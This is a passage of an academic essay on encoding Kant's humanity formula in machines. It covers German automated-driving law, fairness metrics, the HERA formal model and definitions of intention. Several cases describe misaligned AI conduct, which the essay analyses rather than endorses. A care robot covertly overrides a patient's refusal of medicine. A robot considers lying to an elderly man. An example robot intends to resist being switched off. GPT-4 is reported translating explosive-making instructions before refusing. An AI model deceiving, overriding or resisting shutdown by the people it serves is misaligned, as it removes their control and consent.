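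A lexical ordering ranks considerations the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The program might first look for the option with the fewest deaths and use its score only to break ties. It then always has an answer, even when the brakes fail. But it would kill one person to prevent two killings, which is the kind of trade Nozick described. A programmer could make it count only killings it would itself commit now. Bader accepts that a rule relative to the agent and the time can produce inviolability, but he objects that such a rule attaches disvalue to the agent's own actions and no longer rests on the worth of humanity.

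Lexical orderings have their own problem with risk, because two options almost never carry exactly the same chance of a death, so the second consideration almost never affects the choice. For example, the car would drive at walking pace for hours to reduce the risk of a death by one in a billion.

A programmer can also keep the single score but ban certain information. The program must then make the same choice in any two situations that differ only in, say, the ages of the people involved, so nobody loses out for being old. But the ban does not prevent the program from killing one person for the sake of two, or for the sake of 1,100,000 minutes. Other data may also reveal the banned information, as walking speed does with age. And people often need information about others to treat them well. For example, a driver who sees that the man on the crossing is frail should give him more time.

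### The German rules on automated driving

German rules for driverless cars have used all three of these designs, and they draw on a court case about shooting down passenger planes. Germany passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its most controversial section, according to *On treating persons as ends* (Moller, 2006), let the defence minister order such planes shot down. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), the Federal Constitutional Court found this incompatible with human dignity where innocent people were on board. The court reasoned that the passengers and crew could neither escape nor influence what happened, and that the state would be treating them "as mere objects in its rescue operation to protect others". The whole provision was void in any case because the federation had lacked the power to enact it, according to the court's press release,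 *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

The judges rejected the argument that passengers consent to the risk of being shot down when they board, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others had argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The judges replied that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live, and that people on the ground could rarely be sure the passengers would die. A pilots' association had told them that information about a suspicious plane is vague even in perfect weather. The judges accepted that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but said it must do so by constitutional means. They held that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would not violate the attackers' dignity, because holding them responsible for what they have set in motion treats them as persons.

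The judges wrote that the state would kill the passengers "as a means to save others", but on Kerstein's definition of using a person, the state would not be using them, because their presence contributes nothing to its end. Shooting down the same plane without them would save just as many people. The judgment makes better sense as a ban on the state's deliberately killing innocent people, whether or not it uses them. A program that applied Kerstein's definition and checked only for mere use would have permitted the order.

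Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the same court, later chaired a commission that drew up guidelines on automated driving for the transport minister. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules. Rule 7 sets a lexical ordering, requiring cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. Rule 9 bans the use of information about people, forbidding "any distinction based on personal features" such as age or gender. It adds a hard constraint: "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another."

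The commissioners knew that ranking people above property could go wrong, because property damage could also injure people, as when a road tanker spills oil or a city's power grid collapses. They kept the ranking because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

The commission had more trouble with the ban on offsetting, because Rule 9 also allows general programming to reduce the number of injuries. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, when nobody knows who those few will be. On this argument, a car may minimise casualties if its programming reduces the risk to every road user equally. Suppose a car is heading for five people and could swerve into one. If you are equally likely to be any of the six, a policy of swerving reduces your chance of death from five in six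 to one in six. But a man who always cycles alone will more often be the one than among the five, and the policy may make him less safe. A programmer therefore needs statistics about who travels with whom to know whether the commission's condition holds.

The commissioners still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They added that if several lives are already in immediate danger, it seems reasonable to choose the course that would kill the fewest people. They could not agree on how to reconcile these positions, and asked for further studies.

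TUM's interview about the guidelines, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, distinguishes the hijacking case on the grounds that the plane contains real, identifiable people, while programmers do not know who the victims will be. This distinction is unconvincing because the members of parliament who passed the Aviation Security Act did not know who would be on a hijacked plane either, and a car that swerves also hits a real person. Kirchmair (2023) gives a better reason in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which is that shooting down a plane almost certainly kills everyone on board, whereas a car's software usually compares uncertain chances of collision and injury.

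The Autonomous Driving Act came into force in July 2021. Section 1e(2) no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act now requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. In Kirchmair's translation, the system must be "designed to avoid and reduce harm". If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, the system must consider their importance, with human life "having the highest priority". If the choice is between human lives, the system must "not provide for further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". Kirchmair's translation of the last condition uses "harm", but the German text in Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (2026) uses *Gefährdung*, endangerment, so the condition applies to risks as well as actual injuries.

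The lexical ordering and the information ban therefore became law, but the hard constraint did not. Parliament did not forbid manufacturers to offset victims against one another, or require them to save the greater number. A car that steers towards the smaller group would probably comply, as would one that stays in its lane. Kirchmair objects that this leaves life-and-death decisions to private companies. He argues that the law should favour protecting the larger group, because the state has a duty to protect life and a car that never swerved, or chose at random, would let more people die.

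A 2022 decree added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", which forbids manufacturers to rank the protection of people outside the car below that of its occupants. A Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their owners' safety ahead of pedestrians', which would have let customers buy safety by putting other people at greater risk. A European Union regulation of the same year contains a similar rule and also bans weighting by personal characteristics. The regulation requires cars to take account of road users' vulnerability, so engineers have to use the fact that a pedestrian is frail without treating his life as worth more or less because of it.

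These rules express some of what Kant meant by dignity, since they put people above property and do not rank one person's worth above another's. They do not mention consent or the use of a person as a means. They also do not require a car to further anyone's ends, for instance by stopping to help the victim of an accident it did not cause.

### Fairness metrics

Programs that grant loans or assign grades raise the question of dignity even though they don't threaten anyone's life. Computer scientists test such programs with fairness metrics, which measure how differently a program treats groups of people. Under demographic parity, a bank approves the same share of applicants from each group. Under equal opportunity, it approves the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay.

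Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, criticised this field for relying on utilitarian ideas. They classed equal opportunity, and every other metric based on a program's errors, as utilitarian because such metrics measure the consequences of decisions. They counted twelve of these among the fourteen group metrics in one survey. They considered demographic parity more Kantian because it concerns how the program treats people. They also favoured counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different group. Both metrics also have a practical advantage, since they don't require a bank to know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, which is hard to find out.

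Their classification is hard to defend. A utilitarian would add up the costs and benefits of all the bank's decisions, whereas equal opportunity can require the bank to accept a worse total to treat people equally. A bank can also satisfy demographic parity while ignoring individuals. If a hundred people from each of two groups apply for loans, a bank that carefully chooses forty from one group and draws forty names from a hat for the other meets the metric. Mougan and Brand warn against merely meeting a quota, and they acknowledge that a program deciding at random would count as treating everyone equally.

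Mougan and Brand's examples make a better case than their classification does. In 2020 an algorithm for grading English school-leavers relied partly on their schools' past results, so a brilliant pupil at a weak school could lose marks because earlier pupils had done badly. A lender also refused a mortgage to a Black couple in North Carolina because one of them was a contract worker. They point out that a bank does not use voluntary applicants merely as means, so if it wrongs them, it does so by failing to treat them as ends. Hiding the couple's race from the lender's program would not have helped, since the stated objection was to contract work. The program needed to weigh other facts about them, such as their high credit scores, their savings and their current rent, which was higher than the mortgage payments would have been.

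## A formal model of means, ends and permissibility

The German traffic rules and the fairness metrics leave out the idea of using a person as a means. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) make this idea central to a version of the humanity formula (the "second formulation") that a computer can apply. Their rule is that an action must treat as an end everyone it treats as a means. They define both terms by what the action causes and whom it affects.

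They call the result a "rational reconstruction" and say they are not trying to find the correct interpretation of Kant. Departing from the *Groundwork* is therefore not an error by their own standard. But they also hope that care robots, self-driving cars and robotic tutors will use the definitions to make moral judgments, so it is fair to test the definitions on cases.

### The parts of the model

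A *Kantian causal agency model* has eight parts. Lindner and Bentzen introduce them with the example of a person who presses a light switch in order to read a book.

| Part | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | actions | press |
| *B* | background conditions | bulbBroken |
| *C* | consequences | lightOn, canReadBook |
| *F* | an equation for each consequence | see below |
| *G* | the goals of each action | canReadBook |
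| *P* | moral patients, including the agent | the reader |
| *K* | who is affected by what, and whether well or badly | (canReadBook, reader, +) |
| *W* | situations, each with exactly one action performed | press is true, bulbBroken is false |

The equations say how each consequence depends on other variables:

```
lightOn := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken
canReadBook := lightOn
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The light goes on if the reader presses the switch and the bulb is not broken, and the reader can read if the light is on. No variable may depend on itself, directly or through other variables, so a computer can always work out the consequences step by step from the action and the background. Because every variable is either true or false, the model has no probabilities and marks a paper cut and a lost leg with the same minus sign, regardless of severity.

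Causation in the model means but-for causation. Bentzen and Lindner (2017), in an earlier version with the same title, use a slightly simpler notation for it:

```
y ⇝ φ   iff   M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ   and   M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ
```

Here *y* causes φ in situation *w* of model *M* if *y* and φ are both true, and φ becomes false in the altered model *M*{¬*y*}, where *y* is forced to be false and the other equations are unchanged. Forcing "press" to be false leaves the reader in the dark, so pressing the switch is a but-for cause of being able to read. The intact bulb is also a but-for cause.

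This test misses some causes. If someone shoots a man who is about to die of poison anyway, the shot is not a but-for cause of his death. Lindner and Bentzen accept this because none of their examples needs a subtler definition.

### Ends, means and the rule

The remaining definitions use *v* ▷ *p* for "*v* affects patient *p*", with a plus or minus sign for a good or bad effect. The large ⋁ means "for at least one" and the large ⋀ means "for every". An action treats *p* as an end under this condition:

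```
End(p):   ⋁g (Goal(g) ∧ g ▷+ p)   ∧   ⋀g (Goal(g) → ¬(g ▷− p))
```

In words, at least one of the action's goals affects *p* positively, and none affects *p* negatively.

Lindner and Bentzen found "treated as a means" less clear and offer two definitions. They call the narrower one Reading 1:

```
Means1(p):   ⋁v ((a ⇝ v ∧ v ▷ p) ∧ ⋁g (v ⇝ g ∧ Goal(g)))
```

The variable *v* can be the action *a* itself or one of its consequences. An action treats *p* as a means if it brings about something that affects *p*, for better or worse, and that is also a but-for cause of one of the action's goals. Reading 2 drops the link to the goal:

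```
Means2(p):   ⋁v (a ⇝ v ∧ v ▷ p)
```

On Reading 2, an action treats as a means everyone affected by it or by anything it brings about. This includes everyone who counts as a means on Reading 1. The modeller chooses a reading and then applies the rule:

```
Permitted(a):   ⋀p (MeansN(p) → End(p))
```

An action is permitted if and only if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

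Under both readings, a person is treated as a means only if they are affected. Lost hikers who secretly follow an experienced walker down a mountain do not treat him as a means, because following him does not affect him. This fits the common judgement that they do not wrong him.

Reading 1 misses some cases because it uses but-for causation. Suppose a swindler makes the same false promise to two lenders, needs only one loan and gets both. If either lender had kept his money, the swindler would still have reached his goal, so neither payment is a but-for cause of it. If the payments are the only things in the model that affect the lenders, then under Reading 1 the swindler treats neither of them as a means.

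### The trolley case

In the standard trolley case, a tram will kill five people unless the agent pulls a lever, which sends the tram down a side track where it will kill a sixth. In the equations, the five survive only if the agent pulls the lever, and the sixth survives only if the agent does not. The goals of pulling the lever are the survival of each of the five. Surviving affects a person positively, and dying affects them negatively.

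Under Reading 1, the rule permits pulling the lever. The sixth person's death does not help save the others, because they would still survive if the lever were pulled and an intervention kept that person alive. So the agent does not treat the sixth person as a means, and it doesn't matter that none of the goals benefits that person.

On Reading 2, the rule forbids pulling the lever because the sixth person is treated as a means and gains nothing from the action's goals. Dying because of the action is enough to count as being treated as a means on this reading. Bentzen and Lindner add that both readings permit the agent to leave the lever alone.

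They think Reading 1 is probably closest to what people informally mean by treating someone as a means, and Reading 2 is closer to what some expect of Kantian ethics. Some evidence suggests that people make the distinction in Reading 1. Scheutz and Malle note that people in earlier research found a killing less acceptable when it was the means of saving others than when it was a side effect. Reading 2 hardly defines "means", because a driver who splashes a pedestrian on his way to work affects her, but nobody would say he used her to get there.

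The permission under Reading 1 also depends on how the modeller records the harm. Lindner and Bentzen attach the harm to the sixth person's death. The modeller could instead record that *pulling the lever* affects the sixth person negatively, which is equally true. Pulling is a but-for cause of the five survivals, so the sixth person would then count as a means, and Reading 1 would forbid the action too. This way of writing the model has precedent, since Lindner and Bentzen attach effects directly to the action in their models of suicide, amputation and the false promise.

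Anyone modelling the hijacked plane would face the same choice, because the facts fit two models. The passengers are means to saving people on the ground if the model represents the plane's destruction as affecting them, but not if it represents their deaths as a separate consequence of that destruction.

### Flowers, taxis and loans

Lindner and Bentzen's most distinctive example involves no harm. Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled:

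```
alice_glad := give
celia_glad := alice_glad
Goal_give = {celia_glad}
K = {(celia_glad, Celia, +), (alice_glad, Alice, +)}
```

Alice's happiness affects her and is a but-for cause of Bob's goal, so he treats her as a means. His only goal is Celia's happiness, which has no effect on Alice in the model, so he does not treat Alice as an end. The rule therefore forbids the gift on both readings. If the modeller adds `alice_glad` to Bob's goals, the rule permits the gift, even though Bob gives the same flowers and both women are still happy.

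Lindner and Bentzen call the original gift immoral. They point out that utilitarianism would permit it, as would the principle of double effect, which allows some harmful side effects but no harm used as a means. The model captures something here that a sum of benefits cannot. But many people would say that Bob's attitude is wrong and that he may still give the flowers. Kleingeld's distinction between the act and the maxim allows for this, whereas the model gives one verdict for both.

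The rule is also very demanding. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that it requires a taxi passenger to include the driver's earnings among her goals. A passenger who pays the agreed fare but only wants to get across town acts impermissibly under the rule, although hardly any account of using people merely as means would condemn her. They add that someone fighting off a murderer must also aim at something good for him, such as keeping him out of jail. On Reading 2, the rule would forbid shooting down a plane carrying only its attackers, which the German court allowed.

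### Kant's four examples

In the suicide model, Bob is in pain and his goal is death. The suicide affects him and causes his goal, so he treats himself as a means. The modeller does not list death as having any effect on Bob, because a person who no longer exists cannot benefit from anything. Bob therefore does not treat himself as an end, and the rule forbids the suicide. The same rule permits him to have a leg amputated to save his life, because he benefits from surviving.

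The verdict on suicide depends on naming death as the goal. Kant describes the man as using himself to keep his condition bearable. If the modeller enters relief from pain as the goal, with a positive effect on Bob, the rule permits the suicide. Lindner and Bentzen could answer that the dead feel no relief. That may be right, but it is a philosophical premise that the modeller has to supply.

In the false promise example, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping it forever. Borrowing affects Alice and brings about Bob's goal, which harms her and does her no good, so the rule forbids it. The model has no variable for the promise or for Alice's false belief, and a model of theft would look the same. An honest borrower who wants a car, and will repay only because he has to, also fails the test because none of his goals benefits Alice. The model therefore agrees with Kant that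 the dishonest loan is wrong, but partly for a reason that would also rule out many honest loans.

Lindner and Bentzen represent the man who ignores others' hardship with a case in which Alice is drowning and Bob can rescue her or refrain. The basic rule permits both, since Bob does not use Alice by refraining. They therefore add a *meritorious principle*, which requires the agent to choose, from the actions that pass the basic rule, one whose goals benefit the most patients. Rescuing has one beneficiary and refraining has none, so Bob must rescue her. If several actions tie for the most beneficiaries, he may choose any of them.

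The principle takes into account how many people benefit but not how much each person gains. An action that aims to give six people a biscuit each would therefore be preferred to one that aims to save five lives. The principle also widens the gap between the trolley verdicts. On Reading 1, pulling the lever becomes required instead of merely permitted, while on Reading 2 the agent must refrain.

Even the claim that the basic rule permits Bob to refrain depends on how the equation for Alice's drowning is written. Lindner and Bentzen write that she drowns if there is an accident and Bob does *not rescue* her. The modeller could instead write that she drowns if there is an accident and he *refrains*. Bob must either rescue or refrain, so the two equations agree in every situation the model allows. However, refraining is a but-for cause of the drowning only in the second version, because setting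 "refrain" to false in the first does not make "rescue" true. In the second version, Reading 2 forbids Bob to refrain, even without a meritorious principle.

The model cannot account for Kant's duty to develop one's talents, as Lindner and Bentzen admit. If Bob could become a great artist but prefers to take life easy, neither choice uses anyone merely as a means. Both choices have a goal that benefits Bob, so the meritorious principle gives a tie. Adding an audience that would enjoy his paintings would break the tie, but for the wrong reason, since Kant considers the duty one that Bob owes to himself. Lindner and Bentzen say they are unsure what furthering humanity could mean beyond the feeling of happiness, and leave the case for further research.

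### The HERA software

Lindner and Bentzen implemented the definitions in HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library for robots that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) introduced. One concern behind the project was that a robot that only optimises might do considerable harm because the final result scores best.

To use HERA, a programmer writes a file listing the actions, background conditions, consequences, patients, equations, effects and goals. She marks one action as performed, and HERA computes that action's consequences. The core of HERA is a model checker, a program that determines whether a logical formula is true in a given model. In Lindner and Bentzen's demonstration with the suicide file, HERA returns "True" for the claim that Bob is a means on Reading 1, "False" for the claim that he is an end, and "False" for the principle as a whole.

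HERA also includes utilitarianism, a do-no-harm principle and the principle of double effect, so *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, classes it as a hybrid system. *Machine Ethics*, a set of University of Edinburgh slides for a hands-on class, covers versions of HERA in the programming languages Python and Prolog and asks students to implement the suicide and false promise cases. The latest Python release listed on *ethics* (2019), a page of the online package archive piwheels, dates from October 4, 2019.

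HERA encodes a version of the humanity formula and computes which actions it permits. The rule would guide a robot's behaviour only if the robot's control software also blocked the actions that HERA classifies as impermissible.

### A robot that hides medicine

The following case, which Lindner and Bentzen do not discuss, tests their definitions. Ruth is elderly and fully competent to make her own decisions. She has refused a medicine because she dislikes its side effects. Her care robot's goal is her health, so it hides the medicine in her porridge. The alternative is to leave it out.

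```
A = {hide, leave}
B = {refused}
C = {swallows, healthy}
P = {Ruth, robot}
F = {swallows := hide,  healthy := swallows}
K = {(swallows, Ruth, −), (healthy, Ruth, +)}
Goal_hide = {healthy},  Goal_leave = ∅
W: refused is true; exactly one of hide and leave is true
```

Hiding the medicine causes Ruth to swallow it, which affects her and causes the robot's goal, so the robot treats her as a means on both readings. Its goal is her health, which affects her positively, and it has no goal that affects her negatively. `End(Ruth)` is therefore true, and the rule permits the robot to hide the medicine.

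The meritorious principle goes further and *requires* the robot to hide the medicine, because hiding it has a goal that benefits one patient, while leaving it out has no goal.

The model includes Ruth's refusal, but no equation uses it, so changing it from true to false would not alter the verdict. The modeller might try to repair this by adding a consequence called `overridden`, which is true when the robot hides medicine that Ruth has refused, and which affects her negatively. The rule would still permit the action, because Ruth already counts as a means, and whether she counts as an end depends only on the effects of the robot's *goals*. Overriding her is not one of those goals, and the robot could achieve them equally well if she had agreed.

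Another possible repair is to read the plus sign more strictly, so that an effect is positive only if it furthers an end the person has adopted. The model would then no longer count an uncle as treating his niece as an end when he pays for piano lessons she does not want. The repair does not help in Ruth's case, because she wants to be healthy too, but objects to this way of achieving it.

The robot's act would be wrong on most consent-based accounts of mere use. Ruth has not agreed to take the medicine, and she cannot stop the robot by refusing because she doesn't know what is in the porridge. The act also fails Korsgaard's test, since hiding the medicine would not be the same act if Ruth knew about it and could push the bowl away. Parfit's idea of rational consent might permit it if the medicine did her enough good. The model is more permissive still, because any benefit to Ruth is enough,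 however small.

### Adding consent

A more promising repair changes the rule itself:

```
Permitted(a):   ⋀p (MeansN(p) → (End(p) ∧ Consents(p, a)))
```

The new variable `Consents(p, a)` is true if patient *p* consents to action *a*. It is false for Ruth and the hidden medicine, so the rule now forbids the robot from hiding the medicine. If the robot offers her the medicine openly and she changes her mind, the variable is true and the rule permits the robot to give it to her.

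Under the new rule, the agent would need the consent of the five people on the trolley track to save them. A goal is a but-for cause of itself, since forcing it to be false makes it false, so the five count as means to their own survival. This was harmless while they also counted as ends. Requiring *v* and *g* to be different variables in Reading 1 solves the problem in this case, but the rule would still need an exception that lets the surgeon presume an unconscious patient's consent.

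The programmer could instead replace the condition about ends with consent. Taxi passengers and honest borrowers would then pass without having to aim at anyone else's benefit. But Bob presumably consents to his own suicide, so the model would no longer match Kant's verdict that it is wrong. Keeping both conditions would preserve that verdict, but taxi passengers would again fail unless they aimed at someone else's benefit.

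Whichever rule the programmer chooses, someone outside the model has to set the consent variable, and HERA accepts either "true" or "false". To set it to "false" in Ruth's case, someone must decide that her yes to the porridge was not a yes to the medicine, that she was competent when she refused the medicine, and that she has not changed her mind since.

### Goals and effects entered by hand

HERA already relies on the modeller for many things, and consent would be another. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the concern that a human has to build the causal models in advance and that the agent cannot revise them in response to new information or a new environment. A robot moved from Ruth's kitchen to a hospital ward would need new models.

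Every method of moral judgement needs facts, and a human judge relies on witnesses for them. This is a fair defence of having the modeller enter facts such as whether a bulb is broken. It is weaker when an entry already contains a moral judgement, such as whether death can benefit Bob or whether pulling a lever itself affects the person on the side track, because the modeller has then made much of the moral judgement before the program runs.

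Goals are the easiest entries to abuse. Suppose a surgical robot removes a sleeping woman's kidney without her permission to save another patient. If its only goal is to save that patient, the rule forbids the operation. If its designer adds the goal of giving the woman a gift voucher, she benefits from one of the goals and none of them harms her, so the rule permits the operation. The loss of her kidney does not count against her being an end, because it is only a means. The robot does not have to deliver the voucher, because the definition does not require a goal to be achieved.

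The model also doesn't tie the listed goals to the robot's behaviour. A passenger who really cares about her driver's livelihood would look for another way to pay him if her card failed, but listing a goal in a HERA file doesn't make the robot look for another way to achieve it. Researchers have proposed ways to infer an agent's goals from its actions, which would at least make a false list easier to detect.

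Ignorance also counts as an excuse in the model. Lindner and Bentzen intend the model to represent what the agent considers possible, so an agent uses someone only if it *knowingly* affects them. But a robot that never checks whom its actions affect would then be excused, and on Kleingeld's account such culpable ignorance is no excuse.

### From single actions to plans

The Kantian rule applies to one action at a time, but a robot usually carries out a sequence. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends several of HERA's other principles to whole plans. It does not include a Kantian principle, but its principle of doing no instrumental harm partly overlaps with the Kantian rule. It forbids a plan if something bad in the plan's final state is a means to the plan's goal.

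To test whether a fact is a means, the model deletes it from the effects of some of the plan's actions and checks whether the goal still comes about. The test covers every selection of actions because two actions may produce the same fact. If a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, for instance, an object in the room stays visible until both are gone. Checking every selection solves part of the problem with but-for causes, but it takes more computing time. It would not catch the swindler with two lenders if the model records their payments as two separate facts.

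The principle permits pulling the lever in the trolley case and forbids pushing the heavy man off the footbridge. It can also forbid hiding Ruth's medicine, if the modeller gives a negative value to her having taken it. But if losing a leg has a negative value, the principle would also forbid the amputation that saves Bob's life, even if he has asked for it. To separate these cases, the modeller would have to let the values depend on consent, which the principle does not mention. As in the Kantian model, the values are part of the problem description.

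### How people judge such robots

Lindner and Bentzen said they were investigating whether people find Kantian reasoning appropriate in social robots. Lindner's group has run several experiments with Immanuel, a talking robot head. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen had people discuss with Immanuel whether a lie was permissible. The robot first signalled uncertainty, then disagreed with whatever view the participant took and asked for a justification.

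*An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) used a case much like Ruth's. Immanuel told thirty students about a robot called Jonas, whose job was to get an elderly man with a weak heart to exercise and eat well. When nothing worked, Jonas considered lying to him by saying that it would end up in the junkyard if it failed. A hidden experimenter controlled Immanuel, so the participants were not talking to a robot that reasoned with HERA.

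Sixteen students wanted Jonas to lie and fourteen were opposed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median blame was 35 when Jonas lied and 10 when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Nine of the students' arguments appealed to the usefulness of the lie, seven to the man's responsibility for his own health, and five to the betrayal of his trust.

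Wächter and Lindner then compared utilitarian, deontological and value-based robots across four dilemmas. They mention the Kantian model but leave it out of the comparison. That model would permit Jonas to lie, since his goal is the man's health, and the meritorious principle would require the lie if the alternative had no beneficial goal. Their deontological robot follows the rule "do not lie" and would refuse. If they had included Lindner's own model of Kant, a supposedly deontological theory would therefore have matched the utilitarian robot in this dilemma.

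Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied open force instead of deception in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*. In their story, set in 2035, a patient refuses medication and a doctor orders a nurse to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse, either a human or a robot, has reason to think the medicine is not absolutely necessary. The nurse then either forces the patient to take it or leaves the patient alone.

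In an experiment with 135 people at a Finnish public library, participants approved less of forcing the medicine on the patient than of disobeying the doctor. They judged the robot more harshly than the human, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but only when it used force. Later experiments found the same pattern when they varied the nurse's competence, whether the patient died afterwards of unrelated causes, and whether the supervising doctor was human or an AI.

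If the robot nurse's goal is the patient's health, Lindner and Bentzen's rule permits forced medication for the same reason that it permits hiding Ruth's medication. The experiments suggest that a care robot following this rule would offend many of the people it was meant to respect, though participants might have been more forgiving if the medicine had been essential. The experiments cannot prove that Kant would forbid the forced medication.

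Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed thirty Finnish care home residents, average age 80, about the robot nurse. Many focused so much on the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Some thought force from a human would be worse, since a human would know what she was doing. Others preferred a human because they could at least ask her why.

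## Formal definitions of intention, deception and consent

A programmer using HERA enters the robot's goals by hand and would have to enter each person's consent the same way. Other computer scientists have defined intention so that a program can work it out from an agent's beliefs and preferences, and have used that definition to define deception. Consent is much harder to define in this way.

### Intended means and side effects

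Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people intend an outcome if they would not have acted as they did had their action made no difference to it. To apply their definition, a program needs a causal model, the probabilities that the agent assigns to different possibilities, and a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. It also needs a reference set of other actions to compare with the one the agent took. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of variables *O* if the following holds for some alternative *a′* in the reference set:

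```
EU(a)  ≤  EU(a′, with O held at the values that a would give it)
```

EU is expected utility, the probability-weighted average score. The condition means that if the agent could have those results anyway, some alternative would be at least as good. The set must also be minimal, meaning that the condition fails for any smaller part of it.

If each death in the standard trolley case scores −1, pulling the lever scores −1 and leaving it alone scores −5. If the five people were going to survive anyway, leaving the lever alone would score 0 and the agent would not pull it, so the agent intends to affect whether the five survive. If the person on the side track were going to die anyway, leaving the lever alone would score −6. The agent would still pull it, so that death is a foreseen side effect.

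An agent who intends to affect something may not intend what actually happens. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die during surgery. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that the intended result be the one the agent values most among those it thinks the action could produce.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss a trolley case in which the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops before it reaches the five people only because it hits a man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, the agent intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and think the single variable suits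 an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) handles side effects with a logic in which agents need not intend every side effect they foresee.

On Kerstein's definition, an agent uses the man if the agent intends his presence to contribute to the end. An agent who intends the trolley to hit him meets this condition. The agent need not intend his death, although that intention might decide a murder trial. A programmer could therefore approximate the definition by looking for intended outcomes that consist in a person's being somewhere or doing something.

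Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use a subtler definition of causation than the but-for test, under which several events can jointly cause an outcome. This definition would cover the swindler who deceives two lenders but needs only one loan, because the two payments jointly cause his success and each is part of that cause.

Choosing the reference set can require a moral judgement. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim but lose his new shoes, or do nothing. He saves George. If a program compares this only with doing nothing, the result is that he intended to save George. If the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, which they call the "moral" action, the result is that he also intended to spare his shoes.

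*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar test to causal influence models, in which some variables are the agent's decisions and others are its utilities. An agent intends to cause an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway. Necessary steps towards a goal also count as intended, so a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first.

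Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose a video app's algorithm earns a reward whenever its user watches, and also earns it automatically when she falls asleep with the app running. The earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends her to watch only when she falls asleep, because that is its best possible outcome, even though it cannot make her fall asleep. Under the newer definition, an agent intends an outcome only when, according to its own picture of the world, its decision is a cause of that outcome.

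Lawyers often want a broader notion of intent. A man who bombs a plane for the insurance may not want to kill the passengers, but he is practically certain that they will die, and the law can treat him as intending their deaths. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, calls this oblique intent and points out that the bomber does not intend any deaths under counterfactual definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), extends such definitions to cover these cases. A program that applies the humanity formula may need both notions. The bomber gravely wrongs his passengers even though he does not use them, since his plan would work just as well with an empty plane.

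### Inferring intentions from behaviour

These definitions require a utility function, which nobody can directly observe in a person or a large neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when an observer guarantees that outcome. They prove that this agrees with their main definition if the agent always finds the best policy, however the observer changes its surroundings, and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

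They apply the test to a program that other researchers had trained to play a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it continued to the right-hand end. The program therefore did not intend to get the coin, although during training it had behaved exactly as if it did.

The test gave a less clear result with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when Ward and colleagues added a sentence in which the user claimed to know already how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user claimed to have that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise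 what the instructions were for, or it may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. To guarantee an outcome in a conversation, the test has to change the prompt, which can also affect the model's behaviour in other ways.

*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) presents a newer method for inferring intentions that does not assume the agent is rational. The model includes both what happened and what would have happened if the agent had not intervened, and the agent's action depends on what would have happened. For example, somebody turns on a heater because the room would otherwise be cold. To find out why people smoke, an experimenter could remove the pleasure of smoking and, separately, the tar that damages the lungs, and check each time whether people still smoke. If they stop only when the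 pleasure is removed, lung damage is a side effect.

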